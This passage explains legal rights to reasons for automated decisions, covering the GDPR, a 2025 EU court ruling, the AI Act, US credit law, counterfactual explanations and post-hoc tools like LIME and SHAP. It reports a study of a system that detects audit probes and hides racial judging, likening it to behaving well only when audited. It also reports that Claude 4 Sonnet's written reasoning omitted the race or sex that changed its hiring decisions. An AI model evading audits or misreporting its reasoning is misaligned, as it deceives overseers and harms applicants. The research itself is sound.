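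Her case could also involve an error that affects nobody else. Even if the drug-risk score that counted a woman's pets' prescriptions as her own had excellent average accuracy and equal error rates across groups, she would still have needed someone to look at her record. Testing a larger sample doesn't help much here, because she is asking what caused the result in one case, and an average can't show that.

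Konrad and colleagues rate contestability, meaning a person's ability to get reasons for a decision and appeal it, as high in American credit law but only medium in medicine and employment. Credit rates higher largely because lenders have had to explain refusals for decades.

### Laws that require reasons

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information this required. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check.

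The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. The court suggested that the company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

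The court considered a complete account of the steps and found it inadequate for this purpose. An expert auditor might want the formula, but the customer needs an explanation she can use to challenge the decision.

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, though the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a human made the final decision. It lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

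Article 86 covers hiring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Applicants probably can't use it much before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

American law has no general right of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Konrad and colleagues recount that in 2022 the federal consumer finance agency said this requirement applied equally to lenders using complex algorithms. The agency later withdrew that guidance but left Regulation B in place.

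Employers and insurers have narrower duties. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background or credit report must first give the person a copy. An insurer must send a notice if such a report leads it to refuse a customer or charge more. People can use these notices to find mistakes in the report, but they learn little about how a model used it. Employer health plans must give specific reasons when they refuse a claim.

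### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2018 as a way to give people reasons without opening the model. If x is the person's data and f is the system, the aim is to find the changed data x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = accept

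where d measures how big the change is. Suppose hiring software scores applicants like this and passes anyone with at least 45 points:

score = 5 × years of experience + 10 × certificates − 2 × months out of work

An applicant with seven years of experience, one certificate and five months out of work gets 35 + 10 − 10 = 35 points. She would have reached 45 with two more years of experience, a second certificate, or no time out of work.

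All three explanations are true, and the employer can choose which to send. Which change is smallest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much people typically vary on that measure. If applicants typically vary by three years, one certificate and ten months, the changes have sizes of 0.67, 1 and 0.5, so the change of five months out of work is the smallest. But she can't change her past, and a helpful employer might report only things she can act on, in which case it would tell her to get a certificate.

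That advice is useful if she wants to apply again, but much less so if she was out of work because she was ill and wants to know whether she has a discrimination claim. The plaintiffs in the Workday case object to this kind of input, and an applicant given only the advice about certificates would not learn that the software used it.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes another method lenders can use, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed and report the biggest shortfalls. Suppose those people average 30 points for experience, 17 for certificates and −2 for time out of work. The applicant is then 5 points ahead on experience, 7 behind on certificates and 8 behind on time out of work, so the employer would have to list her months out of work first. Both methods describe the software correctly, but the choice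 between them determines whether she learns that those months counted against her.

An auditor with only black-box access can search for counterfactuals by running paired tests until one flips the decision. With a language model, though, a flip may be random, so anyone explaining its decisions this way would have to run each version many times.

### How explanations made afterwards can mislead

The points in the hiring example come straight from the formula, so the Regulation B method shows what the software did. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so companies that need reasons for its decisions often use tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of each input after the decision. These tools run many altered copies of a case through the system and measure how the outputs change.

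In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit this. Many of the altered copies look unlike any real person, for example someone aged 19 with 30 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues built a system that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless, irrelevant feature when it detected an artificial copy. The tools then often named the harmless feature as the main reason, and LIME was the easier of the two to fool. The method is similar to making a system behave well only when it is being audited. The study did not show that any company has done this.

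Explanations can also fail without dishonesty. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that use heat maps to explain image networks. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned. Some of the methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned, and a doctor looking at one couldn't have known that.

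A language model can write out reasons for its decisions, which are much easier to read than a heat map but not necessarily more reliable. In the hiring experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning left out the race or sex that had changed its decisions. An employer that copied such reasoning into a rejection notice could be sending a specific, plausible but false account of the decision, perhaps without knowing it.

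A stated reason is a claim that someone can test. If a notice gives five months out of work as the reason for a decision, an auditor can remove the gap from the application, run it again several times and see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the reason was probably wrong, or at least not sufficient by itself. The applicant can't do this because she has no access to the software, and even an auditor needs the version that made the decision. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, and the statute lists version numbers as an example, but it doesn't require companies to keep the old model in working order.
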